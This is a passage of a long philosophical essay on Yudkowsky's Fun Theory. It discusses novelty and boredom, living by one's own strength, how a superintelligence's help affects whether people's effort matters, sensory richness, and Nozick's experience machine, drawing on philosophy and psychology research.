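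Eating could not provide endless novelty by itself, because the number of possible meals is enormous but finite, and someone could eventually try them all. He suggested attaching human drives to open-ended problems instead, and social feelings to multiplayer games of growing complexity. He admitted that an appetite for Rubik's Cubes would be arbitrary, but so is the appetite for fat.

Yudkowsky's condition requires both involvement and novelty. Peer has the involvement without the novelty, while someone who reads through a table of large multiplications gets novelty of a kind but is unlikely to care. It is less clear why the condition should be necessary, and near the start of the same essay Yudkowsky calls his definition sufficient rather than necessary, since other types of fun may exist. This weaker claim allows for pleasures that involve no learning.

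By January 2009 he had become stricter about such pleasures. *In Praise of Boredom* describes novelty, to a first approximation, as "the inverse of the learned". Something is new if it contains a learnable element that earlier insights don't cover. He says people should look for novelty in what they do, with two exceptions. The lowest-level processes, such as cell division, can repeat because other activities depend on them. The most general habits, such as thinking or changing one's beliefs in response to evidence, can also repeat.

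Yudkowsky illustrates the upper exemption with a conscious chess program that enjoys every game as new, until it gains access to its own code and watches the same routine evaluate positions again and again. If it then lost interest in chess, it would be getting bored at the wrong level. He admits to "a small unreasonable fear" that understanding intelligence completely would bore him in the same way.

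He also denies that every intelligent agent would share this taste. An AI that wanted only paperclips would look for better ways to make them for as long as the search helped it make more, and would then use the best method forever. Evolution may have given people boredom because exploring was useful, but they now value exploring for its own sake. An AI that offered novelty only where it was useful would therefore leave out something people want.

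One commenter suspected that this was Yudkowsky's own idea of boredom and not the human one, since many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. Another cited people who play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times, or go bowling. A third replied that such lives probably vary more than they seem from outside, and that these people would find a truly static world unbearable. Both sides could be right if people need some novelty but much less than Yudkowsky does.

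### Whether an endless life must become boring

Philosophers have argued about a similar question since 1973, when Bernard Williams published a paper on the tedium of immortality. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Her father tried out an elixir of life on her, and at 342 she no longer finds joy in anything.

Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give you a reason to go on living, such as the wish to finish a novel or see a child grow up. Many other desires are conditional on being alive. For example, you would rather not have toothache tomorrow if you are going to be here. According to IEET, an ethics institute's website, Williams thought that a meaningful life focuses on fulfilling categorical desires and that an immortal would exhaust them.

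That happens if her character stays much the same. If it changes enough to supply new desires, Williams doubted that she would now have reason to look forward to that future. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the reply closest to Yudkowsky's, that some categorical desires may have no end. It is hard to imagine a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works running out of things to learn.

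The growth of Fun Space strengthens this reply, but it also raises Williams's worry about change. Peer never gets bored because his supervising program replaces his desires, and he no longer cares about anything he cared about before. Yudkowsky's people also change, since they have to grow smarter to reach new problems, and after a million years they may have little in common with the people they were at the start. But they change by learning, so each stage grows out of the one before. Most people already accept this kind of change between childhood and old age, even when it leads to lives they wouldn't have looked forward to as children. Whether it is still acceptable over a million years depends on how much continuity a person wants, not on the size of Fun Space.

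The American philosopher John Martin Fischer answered Williams in 1994 by distinguishing pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat, according to a summary in Against Professional Philosophy (2020). Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may have no wish to do it again. But she can keep enjoying good food, music and sex, provided that she spaces them out and doesn't pursue them obsessively. Fischer saw no reason why such pleasures should ever run out, even in an infinite life, so his answer doesn't depend on finding new problems.

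If he is right, an endless life needs much less novelty than Yudkowsky supposes. Fischer's pleasures fit neither of Yudkowsky's exemptions, because a favourite song is a specific thing to enjoy and nothing else depends on hearing it again. Ziesche and Yampolskiy define fun in a way that accommodates both views. An activity is fun for a mind if the mind can make sense of the information involved and either finds that information new (novelty fun) or enjoys working through it (process fun). Hearing a known song in a different mood can be process fun, whereas washing the dishes is neither. They could not prove that the space of fun is infinite, either for minds in general or for human minds.

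Ben Bramble, a philosopher who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes, judges repetition more harshly than Fischer does. He holds that a pleasure that brings nothing qualitatively new adds nothing to the value of the life as a whole. Bramble can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that Peer's last hundred thousand table legs were worth nothing to Peer, even if he enjoyed making them. But Bramble could count a pleasure that feels new and teaches nothing, such as tasting an unfamiliar fruit, while Yudkowsky might not.

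Bramble's view is hard to accept in full. If the same rule applied to pain, relieving someone's thousandth identical migraine would not make her life any better. He could reply that no two experiences are exactly alike in practice, but then each table leg Peer carves might also count as a new experience. It seems more plausible that repetition adds less and less value than that it adds none. The value may also recover after a rest, as a commenter suggested it does for people who eat strawberries every six months.

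### How many people want a varied life

In *A psychologically rich life* (2021), Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate distinguish a third kind of good life from the happy life and the meaningful one. A psychologically rich life contains a variety of interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. Of the three, it is the closest to complex novelty, though the match isn't exact. A painful divorce might make a life richer in this sense, but Yudkowsky would be unlikely to recommend it as a source of novelty.

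Oishi and his colleagues asked 3,728 people (Guideposts, *What Is Happiness to You?*) whether they would choose a happy, meaningful or psychologically rich life if they could have only one. The participants came from the United States, Germany, Norway, Portugal, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and Angola (Templeton World Charity Foundation, *A Psychologically Rich Life*). A happy life was the most common choice in every country, chosen by 49.7 to 69.9 per cent, while 14.2 to 38.5 per cent chose a meaningful life, according to Scientific American. The share choosing a psychologically rich life ranged from 6.7 per cent in Singapore to 16.8 per cent in Germany.

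In a second study, the team asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted and how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. This suggests that more people miss variety than would rank it first, although the researchers did not preregister either study.

These results are evidence against the view that novelty is the main thing people want. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view, since he lists many ingredients and claims only that losing boredom would ruin most of the future's value. A forced choice shows what people rank first, but people who choose happiness may still need novelty and may assume that a happy life will be reasonably varied. They are also choosing for a life of ordinary length, in which hardly anyone runs out of new experiences.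 People who lived for ten thousand years might rank variety higher, because it could run short.

An AI that tried to make people's lives psychologically richer would also need to be careful about the emotions that come with richness. Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, looked for the emotions that best identify happy, meaningful and rich lives in samples of 158 and 435 people. Grief was among the emotions that identified a rich life in both samples, along with passion and delight in one and thrill and compassion in the other. This is a correlation, and it may only mean that people who get deeply involved with others have more to lose. It doesn't show that a superintelligence should cause grief to make lives richer.

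### Whose novelty counts

One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a time when people can copy insights directly from one brain to another. Copying an insight would take no real effort, and learning it the slow way while pretending that copying didn't exist would be no real victory. The reader concluded that only an insight new to all of "transhumanity" would then be fun, and doubted that the universe contained enough natural problems for everyone.

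Arithmetic supports this doubt. At one a day, a trillion problems would last one person 2.7 billion years. They would last eight billion people 125 days if each person needed a new problem every day that nobody had ever solved.

Yudkowsky's examples mostly suggest that novelty depends on the person. He defines it by what someone has already learned, and the Cube taught him about operators even though the library had a book about it. Children still learn from the Cube, although computers can solve any configuration. Euler knew Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but he found a different one some two thousand years after Euclid, which Ziesche and Yampolskiy count as process fun. On this view, an AI can know every answer without using up anyone's novelty, as long as it shares answers only when people ask. The theorem-lover would still have her problem to solve. She may feel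 that the finished proof makes her effort less real, but that is a worry about challenge, not novelty.

Some people do want to be first. The doctoral student whose lemma ChatGPT proved presumably hoped to contribute to mathematics as well as to learn. If being first is the novelty that matters, every problem the AI solves leaves one fewer for people. Keeping the proof secret wouldn't help, because the AI would still have found it first. It would have to leave the problem unsolved, as the strong claim requires. The only alternative is to say that an AI's discoveries don't count. Secrecy would then be enough, but only until one person found the proof and published it.

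No machine can determine every value of the Busy Beaver function, so even a superintelligence will always have open problems. But any problem left open because the superintelligence couldn't solve it will be far outside human Fun Space. To keep discovery open to people, the superintelligence would have to set aside problems that it finds easy, with enough for everyone who wanted one.

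## Living by one's own strength: when help takes over a life

Suppose a superintelligence sets aside an easy theorem for the theorem-lover. She proves it herself, but the superintelligence chose the problem, judged it within her reach and could have finished the proof at any moment. Whether she is living by her own strength depends on which of two meanings the phrase has.

Yudkowsky's "Living By Your Own Strength" (22 December 2008) is about skills and tools, and whether people can do things for themselves. His *Free to Optimize* (2009), published eleven days later, is about who determines how a person's life turns out. A surgeon who couldn't build her own scanner falls short of the first essay's ideal, but she may be in full control of her career. A hunter who makes his own bow meets that ideal, but he falls short of the second essay's ideal if an AI secretly makes sure that he eats the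 same amount every night, however badly he shoots.

### Tools that people understand

In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky writes that hunter-gatherers strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and whittled their own flutes, then did their own hunting and played their own music. Utopias usually offer people ever neater buttons that do ever less comprehensible things. He wants futurists to ask instead what the inhabitants could do with their own brains and bodies, "or tools they understand how to build", and he thinks these people should seem more formidable than we are.

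An obvious objection is that hardly anyone has ever lived like this. A commenter on LessWrong's rerun of *Living By Your Own Strength* pointed out that our ancestors already divided work among men, women, children and slaves. *Local Ordinances of Fun* (Alicorn, 2012) similarly notes that people ate what others had hunted, listened to music that others played and carried things in baskets that others wove. This is true of individuals, but Yudkowsky puts an ancestral band at around 50 people, and a band could make nearly everything it used, so anyone who wanted to know how to weave a basket could watch someone do it.

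Another commenter on the rerun argued on economic grounds that a team of specialists will solve a mysterious crime much faster than one person working alone, and that most people would rather buy tools from an expert and get on with their lives than make their own.

According to the summary in the rerun, Yudkowsky accepts that today's civilisation needs specialisation but denies that the future has to continue the trend. Specialisation is an efficient way of staying alive, and a society with power to spare doesn't have to be as efficient. Someone who spends eight hours making a chair that she could buy with one hour's wages has lost seven hours. That is a serious loss if her rent is due, but if all her needs are met, she has spent a day learning to make chairs. She could spend much of her life acquiring new abilities in this way.

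This reply shows that people could be more self-reliant, but not that they would want to be. Alicorn might like to play the flute now, without waiting until flute-whittling comes up as her activity for "century seventeen". She thinks Yudkowsky left out what people can do for each other, and that gifts are good. In a conversation with SarahC that she posted under her essay, she adds that she doesn't want to eat bugs for fifty years in a fake savannah while she works out how to fire ceramics. SarahC agrees about the bugs but finds a lack of skill "incredibly demoralizing". She says that for many people she knows, the worst thing in their lives is the awareness that they aren't good at much. Alicorn would let anyone become self-reliant, but she objects to enforcing it.

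One reader joked that she was supposed to complete a singing quest to gain access to flutes. Another replied that this was hardly better, since she would still have to do something largely unrelated before she could do what she wanted. Judith had the same problem with housework, which stood between her and her poems. Whittling is an obstacle for someone who wants to play the flute but not for someone who wants to make instruments, so no single rule about which tools people must make for themselves could suit both. A third reader, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Yudkowsky never meant his laws as rules for an AI to enforce. Nesov thought they train readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias.

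"Tools they understand how to build" is also too strict if it means that a violinist has to understand violin-making. She should at least be able to predict how her instrument will respond to her playing. This weaker condition allows the violin but rules out a button that produces a finished sonata. It also allows a good deal of specialisation, because people who trade with each other still have to be good at something, whereas people who depend on a machine for everything may lose their skills.

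### Two ways for help to go wrong

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky defines optimisation as steering the future toward outcomes that rank high in your preferences. You live by your own strength when you do this to your own future. You don't have to do it perfectly, but you have to understand some of how your actions lead to their consequences. Somebody helps you when they steer your future in roughly the same direction as you do.

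No human helper can foresee everything that might go right or wrong for you, so you still have plenty to do. But a superintelligence might already have used every connection between action and outcome that you can understand, leaving you nothing to do.

Yudkowsky sees two dangers in such help. It may be so strong that people's choices no longer affect whether they get what they want. Or people may believe it is so reliable that they stop trying, as some children with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund do. Either can happen without the other. People who wrongly expect a rescue may stop trying even though the outcome still depends on them. If an AI rescues them in secret, they keep trying but their efforts make no difference.

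### A shortfall of $250

Yudkowsky illustrates the first danger with money. An AI predicts that you will make $999,750 if it leaves you alone. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. You then earn the $999,750 you would have earned anyway. To what extent have you lived by your own strength?

He gives two answers. On the first view, you made 99.975 per cent of the money and the AI contributed the rest. On the second view, you only seemed to control the outcome, because the AI would have given you the whole $1,000,000 even if you had slacked off completely.

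The disagreement is about counterfactual dependence, which is how much the outcome would have changed if the person had acted differently. D is the outcome with effort minus the outcome without it. The table compares several policies an AI might follow for someone who earns $999,750 if she works and nothing if she doesn't.

| The AI's policy | Outcome with effort | Outcome without effort | D |
|---|---|---|---|
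| No help | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Tops up any shortfall to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Covers half of any shortfall from $1,000,000 | $999,875 | $500,000 | $499,875 |
| Fixed gift of $250 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Fixed gift of $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

If she works, the AI that tops up shortfalls and the AI with the small fixed gift each pay her $250. She ends up with a million dollars either way, but D is zero with the top-up and nearly a million with the small gift. The large fixed gift costs 4,000 times as much as the small one and leaves D the same as with no help. The link between her work and her income therefore depends on the form of the help, not its amount. In the essay, a defender of the second view accepts this consequence, saying that the more generous AI "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less".

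The policy that covers half the shortfall lies in between. If she earns e and the AI covers a share s of the gap between e and a target G, she ends up with

e + s(G − e) = (1 − s)e + sG

The second term is the same whether she works or not, so D = (1 − s)e. The share s works like a tax on her effort. If s is one half, she keeps fifty cents of each extra dollar she earns, and if s is one, she keeps nothing.

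Governments face the same choice when they design welfare. A benefit that shrinks as the claimant earns more works like a top-up, whereas the unconditional income that one of Yudkowsky's commenters mentioned is a fixed gift. Governments often prefer top-ups because they are cheaper. Guaranteeing this worker at least $1,000,000 would cost $250 with a top-up but $1,000,000 with a fixed gift, which would have to cover the full amount in case she earned nothing. A superintelligence with power to spare would have less reason to economise, so it could more easily choose the fixed gift, which leaves her effort its full effect.

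D is a limited measure because it compares only two levels of effort. An AI could give nothing to people who earn nothing, but bring anyone who earns at least one dollar up to $1,000,000. D would then be $1,000,000, slightly more than with no AI, even though nothing she did after earning the first dollar would make any difference. One commenter suggested the right correction, which is to ask whether outcomes differ in proportion to actions.

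A larger D isn't always better, either. D is enormous for a farmer who will starve if he misjudges the planting date, and nobody should want to preserve his situation. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky asks for mistakes to have proportionate penalties. Touching a hot stove might give you a painful blister, but glancing away for two seconds shouldn't put you in a wheelchair for life. An AI could protect people from disaster without reducing D much. If it guaranteed everyone $20,000 and added nothing above that, the worker in the table would still have a D of $979,750.

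### Two views and Newcomb's Problem

If the AI waited until the end of the year and then made up the difference, D would clearly be zero on both views, and she could see that working had gained her nothing. But Yudkowsky's AI pays her first, based on a forecast, and then leaves. She already has the $250 when she decides whether to work, so someone who takes the first view can say that, as a matter of physical fact, she will end up with only $250 if she now does nothing.

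Yudkowsky connects this to Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. You see two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already guessed what you will do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that one, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

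Those who take both boxes argue that the money is either already in the opaque box or it isn't, so taking the second box adds $1,000 either way. Those who take only the opaque box point out that people like them nearly always leave rich. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000.

The two camps answer "what would have happened if I had chosen differently" differently. People who take both boxes hold the past fixed and change only the choice. If the worker reasons this way, the $250 stays the same when she imagines slacking off, and D is $999,750. People who take one box assume the prediction changes with the choice. If she reasons like them, the AI would have foreseen her slacking off and given her the whole million, so D is zero. Yudkowsky has the character with the second view say that he takes one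 box.

You can find the second view persuasive without settling Newcomb's Problem. Suppose the AI does this every January for thirty years, before she has done any work that year. If she is going to earn $400,000, it gives her $600,000, and if she is going to be ill and earn nothing, it gives her $1,000,000. When she looks back over her accounts, her income has been $1,000,000 every year, whatever she did. It would be odd to tell her that she had controlled her income all along just because the money always came in January.

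Another reader proposed judging the case by comparing it with a world without AI. The woman in the case would have earned $999,750 there, so the AI made very little difference. The comparison is a good measure of how much the AI gave her, but it can't distinguish the top-up from the fixed gift of $250, and it makes the fixed gift of $1,000,000 look like the greatest intrusion.

A harder objection came from a commenter who denied that her actions had stopped mattering. If she works, the AI gives her a pittance and she earns a fortune. If she doesn't, it gives her a fortune and she lives in idleness. These are very different lives, and she chooses between them. Anyone who accepts trajectory value should take this seriously, because D = 0 for her bank balance doesn't imply D = 0 for her history. But working no longer gets her anything she wouldn't otherwise have had. That would trouble someone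 who had gone to work to support her family, though it may not trouble a painter who would paint anyway.

As with the fair race, it makes no difference if physics determined her income long in advance. Yudkowsky points out that she is part of physics, so the past determines her income through her own decisions. But if an AI surveys the possible outcomes and picks one before she can, it makes the choice in her place.

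### Whether the AI's reasoning matters

The second view seems to have a strange consequence. The holder of the first view asks about an AI that gives her a flat $1,000,000 because it wants her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. This AI gives her the same amount as the AI with the fixed gift, and she ends up with the same money. Yet the holder of the second view agrees that this AI has taken over her life and the other has not. He also wouldn't mind the original $250 if the AI had only $250 to give, or if it had forecast her earnings in less detail.

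This makes what is good for her depend on how the AI reasoned, as well as on what it did and how things turned out. The defender of the first view calls that "a bit scary" and asks how a well-meaning AI is supposed to help someone with such preferences. It also looks inconsistent, because people usually defend taking one box in Newcomb's Problem by saying they care only about what works.

Yudkowsky's second speaker answers that people sometimes care only about getting a result, as with a cure for cancer, and sometimes also care about how they get it. If she doesn't want an outside agent to optimise her too hard, a helpful AI has to respect that, even if the preference is awkward. He adds that the AI's reasoning and action aren't really separate, because an AI that hadn't been aiming at $1,000,000 would hardly have given exactly $250.

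A reader suggested a simpler account, in which the value depends on what the AI would have done if she had worked harder or less hard, and the AI's reasoning matters only because it determines that. If she had stayed in bed, an AI that wants her to have exactly $1,999,750 would have paid her all of it, while the AI with the fixed gift would still have paid $1,000,000. Their policies differ even though their actions happen to match, which explains why only one of them has taken over.

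The proposal also handles the AI that has only $250 to give. It may want her to reach a million, but it would pay $250 whether she worked or not, so its help is effectively a fixed gift and D is $999,750. On this account, anyone could check whether an AI respected her independence from a table of its payments at each level of effort, without knowing what it was thinking.

It is still hard to find out what the AI would have done. If it predicts her perfectly and she was always going to work, the case where she stays in bed never arises. Nesov warned that you can't work out what would have happened just by changing one fact and running the world forward, because changing the present also changes what the past must have been. In practice, people would probably have to look at how the AI makes decisions to learn how it would treat them if they behaved differently. Using its reasoning as evidence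 about its policy is much less worrying than making her welfare depend directly on every detail of its thoughts.

Another commenter suggested that people dislike being steered because most of the agents that could steer our ancestors were selfish, so anyone who didn't resist would have ended up working for somebody else's benefit. If that fully explains the dislike, it may be only a defence against exploitation, with no purpose around an AI that wanted only what was good for us. Yudkowsky could answer as he does about boredom, that people now value steering their own lives for its own sake. I expect readers to differ. Someone who resents a kind and competent manager mainly out of suspicion might stop minding once she was sure of the kindness, but someone who wants to make her own decisions would still mind.

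### Secret help and the motive to try

The second danger depends on what people believe, so an AI might try to avoid it by telling people that it won't rescue them, then rescuing them anyway when things get bad. Yudkowsky remarks that this trick didn't work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the US central bank, presumably because investors had guessed that help would come.

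He concedes that a superintelligence might lie more convincingly. His main objection is that people want to steer their lives, not just believe they do, as Beth might want to have run her marathon, not just remember it. An AI that shares human values would respect that preference, so it wouldn't fool them. In terms of the table, secret topping-up leaves a worker believing that D is $999,750 when it is zero, so she keeps her motive for going to work, but every reason she gives herself is false.

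The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the comments whether Yudkowsky really meant that two people could have identical brain states and different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky confirmed that he did, explaining that fun theory is a moral theory about what should be fun, and that anyone who wants to study a category of brain states should do the neurology of happiness instead. Ord replied that "Fun Theory" was a strange name when fun in the ordinary sense wasn't what mattered. Anyone who agrees with Ord that fun is a matter of experience, and who also thinks that nothing else is good for a person, has no objection to secret help that nobody ever discovers.

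Openness also has a drawback. One commenter said that if he knew someone had made the rules easier than independent life, he would lose all motivation to work. For him, even a fixed gift could be harmful, although it doesn't change D. The amount of help also matters again here, because D measures the difference her effort makes in dollars but not how much she will care about those dollars. An extra $999,750 means a great deal to someone who has $250, and less to someone who has just received a million.

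Yudkowsky would again start by changing people's surroundings, rather than altering people so that they don't relax when they expect help. He most likes help in the form of a world with better rules, stable and simple enough that people can use them as they use gravity, which doesn't adjust to individuals.

### Animals that work for their food

If animals also preferred to provide for themselves, the wish to live by one's own strength might be older than human culture. Yudkowsky cites a commentary in the book *Evolutionary Origins of Morality* for the claim that animals would rather reward themselves than have a caretaker reward them, other things being equal. The commentary calls this the Premack principle, but Yudkowsky noticed that the real Premack principle seemed quite different. He couldn't tell whether the claim was bogus, misremembered or derived in some way that wasn't obvious.

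He was right to doubt the name. The psychologist David Premack's principle is that a chance to do something you do often can reward you for doing something you rarely do, as when a child eats spinach to get pudding. The closest established finding is contrafreeloading, in which an animal works for food even though it could have the same food free.

Glen Jensen coined the term in 1963, after giving about 200 rats a choice between free pellets in a dish and pellets they had to press a lever to get. The more often a rat had been rewarded for pressing the lever in training, the more it tended to favour the lever. That could have been habit, but in 1969 Allen Neuringer reported that pigeons and rats would also learn to work for food with free food in front of them. Researchers have since found the same behaviour in other species, including starlings and monkeys.

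Animals are less inclined to work for food when free food is available if they are hungrier or the work is harder, according to a 1997 review by Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus. Domestic cats are the best-known exception to this preference for earning food. In a study published in 2021, Delgado and colleagues gave 17 cats a food puzzle and a plain tray, and the cats ate more from the tray.

Inglis and his colleagues explained the behaviour as a way of gathering information. An animal that keeps trying an uncertain source of food will know where to go if the easy source runs out. If so, contrafreeloading supports complex novelty at least as much as it supports self-reliance. It also doesn't test the claim Yudkowsky quoted, because a human experimenter fills both the dish and the machine behind the lever. A proper test would offer animals the same food for the same effort and vary only who controlled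 it. The research on effort also found that people tend to choose the easier option when the rewards are equal. Many people may want to direct their own lives, but these experiments on rats and pigeons are weak evidence for that.

### Nozick's result machine

Nozick described several imaginary machines in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The best known is the experience machine, which gives you any experiences you like while you float in a tank. Many people refuse it because they want to make a difference to the real world. Nozick therefore added a result machine, which produces in the world any result you would have produced. He still found these machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

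Unlike the AI that tops up shortfalls, the result machine gives people what they would have earned by working. Suppose one woman would earn $999,750 by working and another would earn $300,000. The topping-up AI brings both to $1,000,000. The result machine gives the first woman $999,750 and the second $300,000, and neither has to work. D is zero for both, since working adds nothing, but their incomes still reflect their abilities and the choices they would have made.

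Most people would probably feel that they had missed something with the result machine, even though it takes account of what they are like. This suggests that they didn't object to the topping-up AI only because it ignored what they were like. They would have missed out on doing the work and on the skill they would have gained from it, which is the concern of "Living By Your Own Strength". A person who never works never gets better at it, even if a machine delivers everything her talents would have earned. An AI assistant that answered every letter as its owner would have answered it would put her in much the same position.

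### Results that can happen only once

Choosing between forms of help is often harder than the example of money suggests. An AI can give you a million dollars without reducing the value of your own earnings, because the two sums add up. Proofs don't add up in this way, because once the AI has published one, the theorem-lover can't make the theorem any more proved. If her goal was for the world to know the theorem, D has fallen to zero.

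Cures are like proofs in this respect, and hardly anyone would want to keep D high for cancer. The case for restraint is stronger where people care a good deal about who decides. A superintelligence might know better than two parents how to bring up their daughter, or better than a town what to build on its empty square. If it put the best answer into effect, the parents and the townspeople would get a good result but have no say in it. *31 Laws of Fun* warns against lives so choreographed that people no longer need to "imagine, plan and navigate their own futures". To avoid that, the AI would have to leave some decisions to people who will make them less well. It could still give advice when asked, and it could tell the town that the ground under the square floods.

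## Sensory richness: lives that engage the body and senses

The townspeople could plan their square entirely on a screen. They would make every decision themselves, and the work might be hard and full of new ideas, but it would hardly engage their bodies or senses. Yudkowsky thinks people who live like this miss something, and in *Sensual Experience* (21 December 2008) he tries to explain what it is without treating the outdoors as mysterious.

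### A tiger and the "W" key

Yudkowsky compares two ways of running from a tiger. In a computer game, you press the "W" key while a picture of a hungry tiger bounds along behind you. On the savanna you run on your own legs, gasping for breath, with the sun on your shoulders and the grass brushing your shins. (One commenter asked what a tiger was doing on the savanna, and another answered that it was eating penguins.)

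The game's tiger is much simpler than a living one, and a player can interact with it in far fewer ways. Less information passes between the player and the game, which Yudkowsky calls low sensory bandwidth. The information also arrives in a form that the brain didn't evolve to handle. The picture on a monitor is meant to give an impression of speed, but it is flat, and the balance organs in the player's inner ear register that she is sitting still. When she actually runs, her whole field of view moves, which engages more of her visual cortex. The strip of brain that handles touch, limb position and muscle strain is also much more active.

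Yudkowsky offers no measurements, but running almost certainly engages more of the brain than pressing a key. He wants a physical explanation for the old complaint that people evolved to hunt and gather, not to work in offices. In his view, an office is as real as a savanna but stimulates the senses much less.

He therefore doesn't object to virtual worlds as such, only to worlds that offer little to the senses, and a spreadsheet can offer as little as any game. He writes that a computer screen is as real as a tiger, and he doesn't deny that games could one day match the sensory richness of the savanna. He sets aside another difference between a game and a real tiger, which is that the tiger could change the rest of your life. He discusses this elsewhere, and he warns in *31 Laws of Fun* that playing one great video game after another doesn't make a life story, however sensual the games are.

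Sensory richness is also different from pleasure. Yudkowsky loves computer programming, but he uses it as his example of an activity that offers little to the senses. He had never ridden a motorcycle, but he doubted that a random moment of a ride would feel better than getting a program to work on the dozenth try. "I win, and I'm happy, but there's no wind on my face," he writes. One commenter had developed a mild feel for code through practice, but said it was more like reading a good description of a motorcycle ride than taking one.

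If programming already offers so much challenge, novelty and joy, it isn't obvious how much worse off a programmer is for not feeling the wind as a motorcyclist does. Yudkowsky thinks programming deserves to be a richer experience, but he doesn't suggest that anyone should give it up to ride motorcycles.

### Better surroundings or new senses

People could fix the mismatch by living in surroundings that suit the bodies they have, or by changing their brains and bodies to suit new kinds of work. Yudkowsky advises novelists to stick mainly to the first remedy, which is also much easier to try. For example, the townspeople could mark out their square with stakes and string, then walk around it.

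The second, more speculative remedy is to change the brain itself. Yudkowsky reasons that we would have brain areas for programming if our ancestors had been writing programs since before they were human. Something clever enough to rewrite a brain without damaging it could add those areas now, along with new senses and new limbs to control.

Yudkowsky supports this with a news story about a paralysed patient who could move only his eyes until researchers linked some of his neurons to a computer cursor. At first the patient tried to move his arm and the cursor jerked about, but when someone later asked what controlling it felt like, he replied that it didn't feel like anything. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that the patient moved the cursor as he would once have moved a finger. The story is encouraging about new limbs but provides little evidence about new senses, because the patient gained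 a way of acting and reported no new sensation.

Yudkowsky would keep the senses people already have, partly because their memories depend on them. But he thinks evolution balanced those senses badly. Sex organs send the brain a very strong signal, while taste buds send a more complicated one. A cook can transform an apple with a little cinnamon, whereas long-term couples have to work much harder for variety. Commenters objected that much of the variety in food comes from the nose, and that good sex involves the whole body. They may be right about the example, but strength and complexity are still different things. An AI that only made every sensation more intense would not make anyone's life richer in Yudkowsky's sense.

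### 162,329 potato chips

Strong sensations can also make an empty activity absorbing. Taste helped our ancestors learn what to eat, but food companies now have an incentive to find out what triggers it and sell that instead. Yudkowsky supposes that some people have eaten 162,329 potato chips, which is about nine a day for fifty years. Peer carved the same number of table legs, and Yudkowsky thinks eating the chips involves even less novelty and challenge.

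A commenter pointed out that eating a chip takes much less time and thought than carving a table leg, so the chip-eater wastes less of his life. This is fair, but it depends on chips being quick to eat. A superintelligence that could design new senses could make carving table legs as hard to resist as salt and fat, and people might then do it all day.

More sensory stimulation can therefore make a life worse. Someone may stick with a dull activity because it feels so good, when boredom would otherwise have led them to a better one. Yudkowsky ends the essay with a friend's wish for a sense devoted to regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, as a reminder that perhaps not everything should be a sensual experience.

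### A perfect simulation

Nozick's experience machine is an extreme case of sensory richness. In his 1989 version, you connect for the rest of your life and forget doing so. You can have the experience of writing a great poem or of loving someone who loves you back, and a random device can add uncertainty. Friendly aliens offer the same machines to everyone, so you needn't stay outside to help others. Philosophers have mostly used the thought experiment to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person who lives it.

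The machine would also meet every requirement in Yudkowsky's tiger comparison. It could send as much information as the brain can absorb, in exactly the right form. Your legs wouldn't move, though his law requires a world that engages people's bodies as well as their senses. But he explains the value of running by what it does in the brain, and the machine could keep the same neurons just as active. It couldn't supply the poem itself, another person who loved you, or true effort and true victory in a race against real runners.

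Most people say they would refuse to connect to an experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent refused in a 2014 study by Weijers, and 71 per cent refused a shorter version in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven. These refusals are hard to interpret. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had ignored part of the set-up, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. People also tend to prefer the life they already have. When Weijers asked about a stranger who had spent half her life in a machine, and had enjoyed herself mostly there, 55 per cent chose pleasure over reality for her.

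The philosopher Roger Crisp proposed a more direct test of sensory richness, which compares two lives that feel exactly the same. In one, a person writes a great novel and makes important scientific discoveries, while in the other, someone has all the same experiences inside a machine. Nobody is choosing whether to connect to the machine, and neither life has more pleasure or sensation, but many people still judge the first life better.

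In a 2017 study by Rowland, more than 90 per cent of people preferred the real life in a similar pair, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they could not answer that the two were equally good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suspect that people prefer the first life because it does more for the world, which might make it morally better without making it better for the person living it. Sensory richness can't be what makes the first life better, because both lives have the same amount.

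It may not be contact with the physical world either. A contributor to Oxford's Practical Ethics blog finds it hard to see why being in the real world matters, and asks what besides pleasure could make a life better in any world, real or virtual. Yudkowsky could accept much of this, because thousands of people who shared a detailed virtual world, and could really lose its races, might have everything he wanted from the savanna. But he is warier of offering people such worlds. *31 Laws of Fun* lists a completely realistic virtual world alongside addictive drugs as a temptation so dangerous that people could never risk a moment's weakness.

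### Parks and pictures of parks

*An Actual Natural Setting Improves Mood Better Than Its Virtual Counterpart* (Browning, Shipley and colleagues, 2020) combined six small experiments with 24 to 82 people each. Participants spent 5 to 40 minutes either in a natural setting or with a simulation of the same or a very similar place, on a screen or in a headset. They rated their feelings before and after.

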